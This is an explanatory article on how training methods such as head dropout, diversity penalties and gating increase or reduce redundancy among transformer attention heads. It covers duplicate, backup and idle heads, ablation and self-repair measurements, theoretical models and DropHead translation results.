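# Training methods that increase or reduce redundancy among attention heads

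## What does it mean for attention heads to be redundant, and how can training change it?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads are the parts that move information from one token's position to another, and each layer has several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use for much of their work, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total.

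Attention heads overlap, and researchers can often delete a good share of them from a trained model with little loss in performance. They call the deleted heads redundant. Redundancy helps engineers who need a smaller model, and it may help those who need a model to survive damage. It hinders anyone tracing how a model arrives at an answer, because spare heads hide the effect of removing anything. Developers can increase or reduce the overlap through training choices. But "redundant" covers several different situations, and a method that produces more of one can produce less of another.

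### What a head computes

A transformer holds a vector $x_i$, called the residual stream, at each position *i*. Every head and every feed-forward block (a small network that works on one position at a time, also known as an MLP) adds its output to this vector. In GPT-2 small, the vector has 768 entries.

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of learned weights, which gives a query, a key and a value, each with 64 entries in GPT-2 small. The dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at position *j* is a score for how much position *i* should draw on position *j*. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights. A fourth matrix, the output projection, maps the 64-entry average back to 768 entries so that it can join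 the residual stream. For a whole layer of heads, with $d_h$ the length of a head's vectors:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h} W_O^h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j, \qquad A^h_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q^h x_i)\cdot(W_K^h x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

A head's queries and keys determine where information comes from, and its values and output projection determine what the head moves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the sum above is equivalent to what most software computes, which is to stack the results of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix. The heads look entangled in that form, but cutting the matrix into one block per head turns the product into the sum.

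Multi-head attention sums the contributions of its heads, so a head can be removed by setting its term to zero. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) multiplies each term by a mask variable, which is 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it. Ablation, dropout and pruning all change the sum in this way, at different times and for different reasons.

Ablation tests a trained model by temporarily replacing a component's output and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some unrelated input (a resample ablation). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so zeroing the head removes that constant as well as the information the head carries. They got noisy results from zeros and used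 averages instead.

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step and is turned off at test time. Standard dropout acts on individual activations, while structured dropout removes whole components at once, such as heads or layers. Pruning removes components permanently. A model's prunability is how many heads or layers can be removed for a given loss of performance, with or without retraining.

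### Duplicate, backup and idle heads

Michel and colleagues called a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if masking it left performance about the same. *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers* (2025) uses the word for heads in one layer of GPT-2 XL whose attention patterns look nearly alike. In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), a "causally redundant" head has negligible influence on the output of its attention layer. A head can meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others.

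Redundancy among attention heads can take three forms. Duplicate heads do the same job on the same inputs while the model is intact. A backup head contributes more when another head is ablated. An idle head contributes little, so removing it changes little.

The difference between duplicate heads and backup heads is an old one in the philosophy of causation, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies it to neural networks. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough to break it, this is overdetermination, which corresponds to duplicate heads. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing but would have broken the bottle had she missed, which is preemption and corresponds to a backup head.

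We can work out the consequences exactly in a toy example with three models, each with two heads. Each model's answer depends on a readout equal to min(1, sum of head outputs), so if one head writes 1, the second adds nothing.

| Model | What the heads write | Nothing removed | A removed | Second head removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (duplicate) | A writes 1, B writes 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
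| 2 (backup) | A writes 1, C writes 1 only if A is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (idle) | A writes 1, D writes 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing B, C or D alone changes nothing. Removing A alone distinguishes model 3 from the other two, because no other head in model 3 takes A's place. Models 1 and 2 have the same results in every column, so no combination of removals can tell a duplicate from a backup here. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to measure what the second head writes before and after A is removed. B writes 1 both times, C goes from 0 to 1, and D stays at 0.

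Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend the reverse experiment in *How to use and interpret activation patching* for cases where either of two parts suffices. It starts from a run in which the behaviour is absent and pastes in one head's output, saved from an intact run. Pasting in B's output raises the readout from 0 to 1. C's saved output is 0, so pasting it in changes nothing, and C looks idle even though it is the backup head.

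In the example, either head can be removed without changing the output only because the sum is capped at 1. Without the cap, model 1 would output 2 and removing either head would halve that, so neither head would be dispensable even though they are duplicates. Mueller conceded that several causes of one effect usually add up like this in real networks, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model.

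*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has since come closer. It maps the circuit (the small set of components and connections behind one behaviour) that GPT-2 small uses to finish a sentence with the right name, such as "Mary" after "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to". The paper labels a connection "OR" if the pasting experiment found it and the removal experiment did not. Cutting one OR connection barely changed the output, and almost all the OR connections feeding a given component came from components with the same function. Because a backup head's saved output is small, this procedure should find duplicates more readily than backups, though it was not designed to separate them. The additive connections contributed far more to the output than the OR ones, so much of the overlap in a real model is probably partial.

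Wang and colleagues had earlier found backup heads in the same task. When they knocked out the heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output, other heads took over, and they guessed that dropout had caused this. Real backup heads usually contribute more than C does while the main heads are intact. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports one whose direct contribution to the right answer was +0.07 in the intact model and +0.21 after the main heads were removed.

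### Measuring resemblance and measuring need

A common way to look for duplicates is to compare attention patterns. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, flatten each head's pattern on a prompt into one long vector, take the cosine similarity of two such vectors, and average over a set of prompts *P*:

$$s(g,h) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(\operatorname{vec} A^g(p),\ \operatorname{vec} A^h(p)\big)$$

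Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two heads lies between 0 and 1. If one head spreads its attention over three tokens as (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another as (0.8, 0.2, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.99. The cosine similarity between the first head and one with weights (0, 0.1, 0.9) is only 0.01. Bali and colleagues found that in small GPT-style models of up to 12 layers, heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours most, and heads in the middle layers least.

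High similarity scores can overstate how redundant two heads are. The attention pattern covers only the query and key half of the formula, so two heads can attend to the same word and write different things about it. Comparing the heads' outputs reveals this difference, but cosine similarity ignores the length of the output vectors, so a backup head that writes faintly in the same direction as the main head scores as a perfect duplicate. Heads can also be similar because none of them does anything useful. The heads that *VTrans* (2024) prunes from BERT, an older text-classification model, include repetitive ones that attend mostly to a marker at the start of the input, to the current token, or broadly to everything.

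All of these scores also depend on the prompts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) avoids this by comparing weight matrices directly. Its score measures how much two heads overlap in the directions they read from or write to. In GPT-2 small, the score ranges from 0 to 64, the number of dimensions available to a head. It does not measure how strongly either head acts on a given text.

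The other approach measures need. Remove head *h* and record the rise in the model's loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\Delta_h = L(\text{model without } h) - L(\text{intact model})$$

Michel and colleagues ran the same test using translation quality instead of loss. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of a large translation model, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and removing 4 of those improved the translations. The other 88 were not necessarily idle, because many heads that can be removed individually without much effect can't all be removed together. When the researchers removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% before quality noticeably suffered, and about 40% in BERT. Duplicate and backup heads would produce this pattern, though an accumulation of small,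 independent losses would look similar.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for sets of heads whose joint removal gives a model an impairment resembling aphasia. In the 50 sets with two or more heads, no head produced the target impairment when removed alone.

A small $\Delta_h$ can also come from self-repair, a change in later components that offsets part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by setting the head's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the score (the logit) of the correct next token, against what the model loses when the head goes:

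$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 directly and its ablation costs only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Repair like that 0.3 often has sources other than backup heads. One is the rescaling before the final readout, where the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a vector from the stream tends to reduce that size, which amplifies everything left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, and zero-ablating one head they examined closely triggered it on every token. Another source is heads that push against the right answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that their opposition is already present in the intact model and only weakens when the heads they oppose are ablated. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that, with ten heads ablated in GPT-2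 XL, increased contributions from other heads and feed-forward blocks supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

Ablating heads in groups could address this, but there are too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 small alone has 10,296 pairs of heads, and far more groups of three or more. Mueller notes that backups are easier to find, because one can ablate the heads already known to matter and see which others then become important. Duplicates offer no such starting point. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by ablating 75% of the heads at a time to estimate what each contributes. Ablation ratios above 50% identified smaller sets of heads that explained the model's behaviour equally well.

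### Where training can act

Randomly dropping heads during training is the most direct way to encourage spare heads. Suppose each head in the toy example is dropped with probability 0.1. Model 3 then has an average readout of 0.9, because it fails whenever A is missing. Models 1 and 2 fail only when both heads are missing, so they average 0.99. Training that rewards a high readout therefore favours duplicates and backups over idle heads, but does not favour duplicates over backups. This argument applies to methods that drop whole heads, such as DropHead. Ordinary dropout almost never drops an entire head, so it should encourage spare heads less.

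A diversity penalty adds a term to the usual training loss that grows when heads are alike, for instance $\lambda \sum_{g<h} s(g,h)$, where $s(g,h)$ measures how similar heads g and h are and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It naturally targets duplicates but may miss backups. If the penalty compares how much heads write in the same direction, it doesn't affect C, which writes nothing while A is present. A penalty on similar attention patterns would probably affect C, since the backups in GPT-2 small attend to the same name as the heads they replace. The easiest way to make B less like A may be to have B write nothing useful, which would turn model 1 into model 3, with an idle head in place of the duplicate.

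Gates let the model learn which heads to remove from the sum. A gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output, and training penalizes every gate that stays open. All three toy models should end up with one working head and one closed gate, so gates should remove duplicates, backups and idle heads alike. The remaining heads then have no substitutes. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) illustrates this with a pruning method of adjustable strength, which removed 34 of 64 heads without much harm. Afterwards, removing any one of six of the surviving heads significantly lowered summary quality.

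Limits on weights or architecture affect redundancy less directly, and their effect is harder to predict. A model with fewer connections should have less room for duplicate or idle heads. Consistent with this, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training with sparse attention cut the number of heads needed to explain 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task from 61 to 9. The count doesn't show whether the other heads became idle or now serve different functions.

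Heads that share keys, as in grouped-query attention, may have less similar attention patterns, although sharing would be expected to make them more alike. *ProxyAttn* (2025) uses a few heads to determine, for all the others, which parts of a long text matter. One head could stand in for all 32 in a Llama model, but a Qwen model in which seven query heads share each set of keys needed about four. The paper suggests that Qwen may need more because its heads share keys so heavily.

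Bali and colleagues found that weight decay, a routine training setting that steadily shrinks a model's weights, made heads in their deeper models more reproducible from one training run to the next. It barely changed how well the models predicted text. Reproducibility differs from redundancy, though, because a head can reappear in every run and also have a duplicate in each one.

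## Do heads become redundant when training does nothing to encourage it?

Heads become redundant in every trained model described below, even without dropout or a loss term that rewards redundancy. Redundant heads in a model trained with dropout are therefore weak evidence that dropout made them redundant. A comparison with the same model trained without dropout gives better evidence.

Training without dropout is also normal practice today. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) explains that developers leave it out because large language models are typically trained on their text only once and so overfit very little. GPT-2 is an exception, with a dropout rate of 0.1 throughout, whereas Llama-2 had none (*STLM Engineering Report*, 2024).

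### Induction heads in a small network

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a small transformer without dropout, then removed its heads in various combinations. They studied induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared. Given the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", an induction head finds the earlier A and copies the 0 that followed it.

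This takes two layers. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "0" also encodes that A came before it. The induction head in the second layer forms a query from the final A, matches it to the key at "0", and copies the 0 to the output.

In the experiment, the letters were images of handwritten characters and the numbers were labels. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to supply that character's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them didn't help. The network had two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward blocks. At first it did no better than guessing between the two labels shown, with 50% accuracy. Then induction heads formed in the second layer and accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%. All eight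 heads in that layer showed some induction behaviour, which appeared first in Head 3 and was strongest there.

| Second-layer heads left in place | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except Head 3 | about 98% |
| Head 3 only | 98% |
| Head 2 only | 75% |
| Head 5 only | 65% |

Removing any single head other than Head 3 changed almost nothing, but the other seven heads together could do nearly the whole task. Testing only single-head removals would therefore have made those seven look idle. The loss fell steadily as the researchers switched heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, even when they left Head 3 off.

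These heads are at least partly duplicates rather than backups. Heads in one layer work in parallel, so removing Head 3 cannot change the output of the other seven, which must already be useful in the intact network. The network answers correctly whenever the correct label has the highest total score, so that label can lose some of its score and still rank first, much as with the capped readout in the toy example.

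The duplication may not be exact. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads form to correct earlier heads' mistakes, and found evidence for and against this. On its own, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, and the other heads also tended to do worse than usual on those sequences, which suggests that the sequences were simply hard. But when the researchers gave each head a perfect attention pattern, so that only its copying could go wrong, Head 3 was relatively poor at copying two particular labels. Heads 1 and 5, which formed later, copied both labels almost without error.

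When the researchers trained the network again with only one second-layer head active, each head reached near-perfect accuracy on its own, though more slowly than the full network. Head 3 plus any one other head learned almost as fast as all eight. The extra heads seem to be a by-product of fast learning, because several heads reduce the loss at once and the loss does not penalize keeping them afterwards.

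Redundancy also appeared in the first layer, where three heads attended to the previous token. When these heads were removed one at a time, only one seemed important, but when only one head was active in each layer, each of the three could support at least one strong induction head. Across five random initialisations, the strongest second-layer heads could again mostly solve the task alone.

Previous-token heads overlap less in other models. In a two-layer model with four heads per layer, *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports that one head did most of the previous-token work, while several shared the induction. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found exactly one extremely selective previous-token head in each of three language models of 124 to 410 million parameters, but induction was spread over more and weaker heads in the larger of its two Pythia models. The amount of overlap seems to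 depend on the heads' job, even within one network.

Heads that look like duplicates on a simple task may also have different roles on real text. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in the same layer, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that one specialises in cases where at least two preceding tokens match, while the other mostly handles shorter matches. The character task has only one kind of match, so it could not have shown this difference.

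### Why surplus heads persist

A mathematical model can show what training does with more heads than a task needs. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, built one simple enough to solve. Its input is a sequence of *L* vectors, each with *D* entries. All are random noise, but one also contains a signal, and the attention layer has to output that vector. The signal combines *F* hidden directions, which stay fixed, in proportions that vary from sequence to sequence. Each of the *H* heads has a single learned vector $k_h$, and the layer averages the heads equally:

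$$\hat y = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\sum_{\ell} A^h_\ell X_\ell, \qquad A^h_\ell = \frac{e^{k_h\cdot X_\ell}}{\sum_{\ell'} e^{k_h\cdot X_{\ell'}}}$$

When *D* is large, a few quantities determine the whole course of training, mainly how well each head lines up with each hidden direction.

At first the heads move together towards the average signal, provided it is not zero. Learning it takes a number of training examples proportional to *D*. The heads specialise only later, as small random differences between them grow, which takes on the order of *D* log *D* examples. In a simulation with *D* = 10,000, two heads learned the shared direction at about time 1 and diverged at about time 10. Heads then learn the remaining directions one after another, starting with those along which the signal varies most.

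Surplus heads keep adding noise in this model because each head's softmax weights must add up to 1. Suppose there are five vectors and two heads, a "plus" head tuned to some signal and a "minus" head tuned to its opposite. When the plus signal appears, the plus head puts all its weight on the right vector. The minus head must still distribute a total weight of 1, say 0.25 on each of the four noise vectors. Averaging the two heads gives the right vector a weight of only 0.5 and each noise vector 0.125.

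More training does not remove this noise. A learned output weight for each head does not remove it either, because the minus head is useless on some inputs and essential on others. Sagitova and colleagues proved that when signals come in opposite pairs, the error of standard softmax stays above a fixed positive level whatever the heads learn, with or without such output weights.

The remedy is to let a head output almost nothing on particular inputs. Softmax-1, a variant of softmax, allows this when all of a head's scores are low by adding an extra term to the denominator. In the example, the minus head would then contribute almost nothing, and doubling the result would recover the right vector. The paper also introduces Bayes-softmax, which normalises all the heads jointly so that the most confident ones dominate. With enough heads, it can reach the lowest possible error on this task.

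The normalisation also affects pruning. The researchers could remove about four of the eight heads with little effect on performance, leaving roughly one for each of the four hidden directions. When they pruned further, performance fell more sharply with the two variants than with standard softmax. Letting heads contribute little or nothing improved accuracy, but it made the network depend more heavily on each head it needed.

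In-context regression gives a different result. Here the input contains example pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the answer for a new case. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, analysed a layer that learns several such tasks at once. For a given task, let $\omega_h$ be the strength of head *h*'s attention and $\mu_h$ its output weight, and let a star mark the head that starts with the largest output weight. Early in training,

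$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\mu_*}{\mu_h} \propto \omega_* - \omega_h, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\omega_*}{\omega_h} \propto \mu_* - \mu_h$$

When one head's output weight for a task is larger than the other heads', its attention for that task also pulls ahead, which widens the gap in output weight. That head ends up handling the task alone, and the other heads' output weights for it shrink to zero. A head that ends up with no task becomes idle.

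That proof assumes a specially arranged starting point. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained all the heads on a single task, starting from ordinary random weights, and every head stayed active. The heads split into a positive and a negative group, and attention was nearly equal in strength across all of them. Two heads did better than one, but earlier work cited in the paper found no further gain beyond two. The third and later heads therefore look like duplicates.

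Surplus heads do no lasting harm in either regression setting, probably because a head without a task is useless on every input, so a fixed output weight of zero can remove its output. In the signal-finding model, by contrast, the useful head changes from one input to the next. Real transformers probably contain both situations, and their value matrices and later layers can filter out some of the noise. The theory shows how surplus heads can survive training, but it can't be used to predict whether those in a particular language model will be duplicates, idle or noisy.

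### How much of the overlap comes from the data

The overlap between trained heads must come from learning, since untrained heads do not resemble one another much. In *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) measured similarity between attention patterns on a scale from 0 to 1, matching each head with its closest counterpart in another layer. In a 24-layer BERT with 16 heads per layer, about 12 heads in a typical layer had a counterpart in the previous layer with a similarity of roughly 0.6 or more. They also prove that two heads with independent random weights should have scores that differ as much as unrelated numbers would.

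The researchers then trained one six-layer model on Wikipedia and another on random data, and measured both models on both kinds of text. The Wikipedia model's heads were more similar to each other on both. BERT's usual recipe includes dropout, but dropout alone would not explain a difference between two models trained in the same way on different data. The structure of natural language evidently contributes to the overlap. The experiment doesn't show which structure is responsible, since random data differs from Wikipedia in almost every respect. It also compares heads across layers, so it provides little evidence about duplicates within a layer like those in the character task.

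*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) covers heads within the same layer, in much larger models. It measures how well a linear formula can predict one head's key vectors from another's. The score, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average. In Llama-3.1 8B, R² averaged below 0.05 with random weights and had a median of about 0.5 after training. When each head was predicted from the five heads that predicted it best, the mean was 0.76.

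Across saved training checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, the key matrices of different heads within each layer increasingly read from the same directions of the residual stream, while the value matrices stayed almost entirely separate. A compression test on the Llama model fits this pattern, since replacing half of the keys with predictions from other heads lowered average accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.0 percentage points, while doing the same with values lowered it by 4.3. Heads in these models seem to become more alike in how their keys can be matched, but much less so in what information they move. They are partial duplicates at most, because two heads with similar keys can still have different queries and attend to different words. The paper does not establish what causes the alignment.

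The number of heads with the same function can also jump partway through training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted OLMo-2's retrieval heads, which find a piece of information earlier in a text and copy it. The count stayed at about 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens of training, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. This result comes from a single training run, and the count doesn't show whether any of these heads could replace another.

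### Predictable attention is not the same as overlapping heads

One measurement appears to show redundancy rising steadily during training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Learning to Forget Attention*, trained GPT-2 from scratch and asked how much of each attention layer's output a linear probe could predict from the hidden state, meaning the residual stream at the same position just before the layer. If *a* is the real output and *â* the prediction, their score is

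$$R = 1 - \frac{\lVert a - \hat a\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

| Training step | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Most of the rise came early. OpenAI's released GPT-2 of the same size scored 0.84. Among individual heads, 34% scored above 0.8 and 25% scored below 0.5.

This score measures whether attention fetched anything that the model could not already have worked out at that position. It does not compare heads with one another. A head that attends only to its own position scores close to 1, even if no other head does the same job, because its output is essentially a linear function of the hidden state. Two heads that both copy an unpredictable name from fifty words earlier are perfect duplicates, but both score low because the probe cannot predict the name. The rise from 0.52 to 0.72 therefore suggests that a simple local calculation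 could replace more of the attention output, but it is not evidence that heads increasingly duplicate each other. GPT-2's standard recipe includes dropout, so the figures may not describe training without it.

### What default training leaves unexplained

Ordinary training can explain duplicate heads and, in the regression model, idle ones. There is less evidence that it explains backup heads. A backup head must be in a later layer than the head it replaces, but the induction heads in the character task were all in the same layer. Explaining compensation after ablation in pretrained language models therefore requires separate evidence.

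The baseline level of overlap also varies with the training data, the number of heads, the normalisation and the length of training, so a fair test of dropout or a diversity penalty has to hold all of these fixed. For example, the number of retrieval heads would differ roughly threefold between OLMo-2 checkpoints from before and after the jump in that number, even though the training method was the same.

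## What happens when whole heads are dropped at random during training?

Head dropout switches off randomly chosen attention heads at each training step and uses all of them afterward. Because a few heads seemed to contribute most of a model's performance, at least four research groups tried head dropout in 2020, mostly in translation models. It usually made models slightly more accurate and less dependent on their most important heads. The models also seem to have relied more evenly on their heads, though the heads did not become fully interchangeable. These models are small and old by current standards, and no one appears to have published a test of head dropout in the pretraining of a modern large language model.

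### How DropHead works

Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, introduced the version known as DropHead. Each training step applies it to every layer of *H* heads as follows:

1. Draw a mask value $\xi_h$ for each head, which is 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise.
2. Multiply the head's entire output $o_h$ by its mask value.
3. Multiply the layer's total by *H/k*, where *k* is the number of heads kept.

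$$\text{layer output} = \frac{H}{k}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\, o_h, \qquad k = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h$$

If a layer has 16 heads and 3 drop out, the outputs of the other 13 are multiplied by 16/13, or about 1.23. This keeps the layer's output at roughly its usual size, so later layers receive inputs of similar magnitude in training and at test time, when all the heads are present.

Zhou and colleagues also varied *p* during training. *p* starts high and falls linearly to 0 during warm-up, the opening period when training updates gradually get larger. It then rises steadily back to its starting value by the end of training. They wanted the early dropout to stop a few heads from dominating and the late dropout to reduce overfitting. The low rate in between lets the model fit its training data.

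The reason for the early dropout comes from an experiment by Michel and colleagues, who pruned heads from a small German-to-English translation model after each epoch (one pass through the training data). They measured quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches human translations. After the first and second epochs, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the BLEU score.

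Michel and colleagues concluded that training determines "early (but not immediately)" which heads are important. This finding fits the V-shaped schedule only loosely. The schedule's early peak comes when the heads are still about equally important, and its drop rate is near 0 just after warm-up, when some heads may be starting to become more important than others.

### Why random removal favours shared work

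A calculation shows why head dropout discourages a model from relying on one head. Suppose a job requires the heads' contributions $c_h$ to add up to 1. Training drops each head with probability *p* and multiplies the remaining heads by 1/(1−*p*), which keeps the average total at 1. Ordinary dropout uses this scaling, and so does *Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues, 2020), a version of head dropout for speech recognition.

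Because the total is right on average, the expected squared error is the variance of the total. The scaled mask for each head has a variance of *p*/(1−*p*), and the variances add up because the heads drop out independently:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_h \frac{\xi_h c_h}{1-p} - 1\right)^2\right] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_h c_h^2$$

The sum of squares is smallest when all the heads contribute equally. With eight heads and *p* = 0.2, the expected errors are:

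| How the heads divide the job | Error with 1/(1−*p*) scaling | Error with DropHead's scaling |
|---|---|---|
| One head does everything | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Two heads do half each | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Four heads do a quarter each | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| Eight heads do an eighth each | 0.031 | almost 0 |

DropHead's scaling favors complete equality among heads more strongly. When eight heads share the job equally and *k* of them remain, the total is (8/*k*) × (*k*/8) = 1, whichever heads drop out. The total is wrong only when all eight drop out at once, which happens about three times in a million. If one head does the whole job, the total is 0 when that head drops out and 8/*k* when it stays, which is too large if any other head drops out.

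Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved a closely related result for the hidden units of a linear network with one hidden layer. Training such a network with dropout amounts to minimising its usual loss plus a penalty with the same factor, *p*/(1−*p*). The penalty is lowest when every hidden unit has equal weight. A transformer is not linear, so the theorem is only a guide to what its heads will do.

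The same view suggests replacing the random dropping with an explicit penalty. *Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) derived such penalties for a transformer's queries, keys, values and feed-forward layers. They matched or outperformed ordinary dropout on image, video and audio tasks, so the benefit does not seem to depend on randomness. The paper did not use a penalty for dropping whole heads, but the formula above suggests what one might look like.

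### Copying old jobs or learning new ones

Zhou and colleagues wanted more heads "to encode useful information". In the calculation above, training rewards a narrower outcome, in which several heads contribute to the same job. An idle head could become useful by learning another head's job or a new one, and head dropout can favour either.

Suppose head A does job X, head B is idle, and nothing does job Y. Each head can do only one job, and an error on Y costs *v* times as much as the same error on X. With *p* = 0.2 and ordinary scaling:

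- If B learns Y, each job depends on a single head, and the expected cost is 0.25 + 0.25*v*.
- If B shares X with A, X becomes safer but nothing does Y, and the expected cost is 0.125 + *v*.

B should learn Y if *v* is greater than 1/6 and copy X if it is smaller. Without dropout, copying X gains nothing, so B should learn Y however little Y matters. Head dropout therefore moves heads from minor jobs to backing up major ones. A higher dropout rate raises the threshold, so more minor jobs fall below it.

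If both heads could do both jobs, it would be best for each to do half of X and half of Y. The two heads would then be exact duplicates, and the loss would fall to 0.125 + 0.125*v*. Real heads can share work like this only to a limited extent, because each has one attention pattern at each position and must split its attention to fetch two different words.

Research on dropping individual neurons also suggests that dropout encourages redundancy. In *Implicit regularization of dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) found that dropout makes the input weights of hidden neurons cluster around a few directions, so many neurons respond to similar inputs. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that small networks trained with dropout store important information redundantly and rely less on individual neurons.

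The number of copies should depend on the dropout rate. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that dropout doesn't encourage a network to make more copies than it needs to withstand the rate used in training. They tested this on small networks that classified handwritten digits, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. When the labels were random, so that the networks had to memorise them, accuracy held up until they had removed about the same fraction of units as dropout removed during training, and then fell quickly. With correct labels, the networks withstood removals about equally well at all three rates. Copying in proportion to the dropout rate may therefore matter most when a network has to memorise.

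### Effects on accuracy

Zhou and colleagues tested DropHead on English-to-German translation, using about 4.5 million sentence pairs and a transformer with 16 heads per layer. They also trained a version with 32 smaller heads per layer and the same total number of parameters. The table gives the median BLEU score of five runs.

| Training method | 16 heads per layer | 32 heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
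| Baseline | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary dropout added to attention | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| DropHead at a constant rate | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| DropHead with the V-shaped schedule | 29.4 | 29.6 |

The paper's main reported gain, 0.9 BLEU, is for the best 32-head model over the 16-head baseline. When the number of heads was the same, the schedule improved BLEU by 0.7 with 16 heads and by 1.2 with 32. Splitting the layers into more heads helped only with DropHead, perhaps because many of the extra heads did little in the baseline.

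Zhou and colleagues set DropHead's rate to 0.2 and also lowered the feed-forward layers' dropout rate from 0.3 to 0.2, because that worked better on their development data. They did not report results for the lower feed-forward rate without DropHead, so some of the gain may have come from that change.

DropHead helped some types of attention more than others. The translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Applying scheduled DropHead only to the heads that carry information from the encoder to the decoder raised BLEU from 28.6 to 29.1. Applying it only to heads within the encoder raised BLEU by 0.3, and applying it only to heads within the decoder raised it by 0.1. Michel and colleagues had found that translation depends most on having several encoder-to-decoder heads. When they left only one such head in the final layer,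 BLEU fell by more than 13 points.

The comparison of schedules casts doubt on the idea that early dropout alone keeps a few heads from dominating. A rate that started high and fell to 0 scored 28.7 BLEU, no better than the baseline, while a rate that rose from 0 scored 29.0. Early dropout seems to have helped only in combination with late dropout. A few heads may have taken over again as the early dropout faded, but Zhou and colleagues reported only BLEU for these schedules, so their results can't confirm this. The V-shaped schedule also beat the constant rate by only 0.2, less than the 0.3 gap between their baseline and the original published score for the same model.

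Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads*, tried nearly the same method and found smaller gains. For each training example, they dropped one of the eight heads in each layer and multiplied the remaining heads' output by 8/7. On English-to-German translation, with a smaller model, BLEU rose only from 27.6 to 27.7. On a much smaller collection of translated talks, it rose from 34.6 to 34.9. The researchers suggested that dropping heads may do more to prevent overfitting when there is less data.

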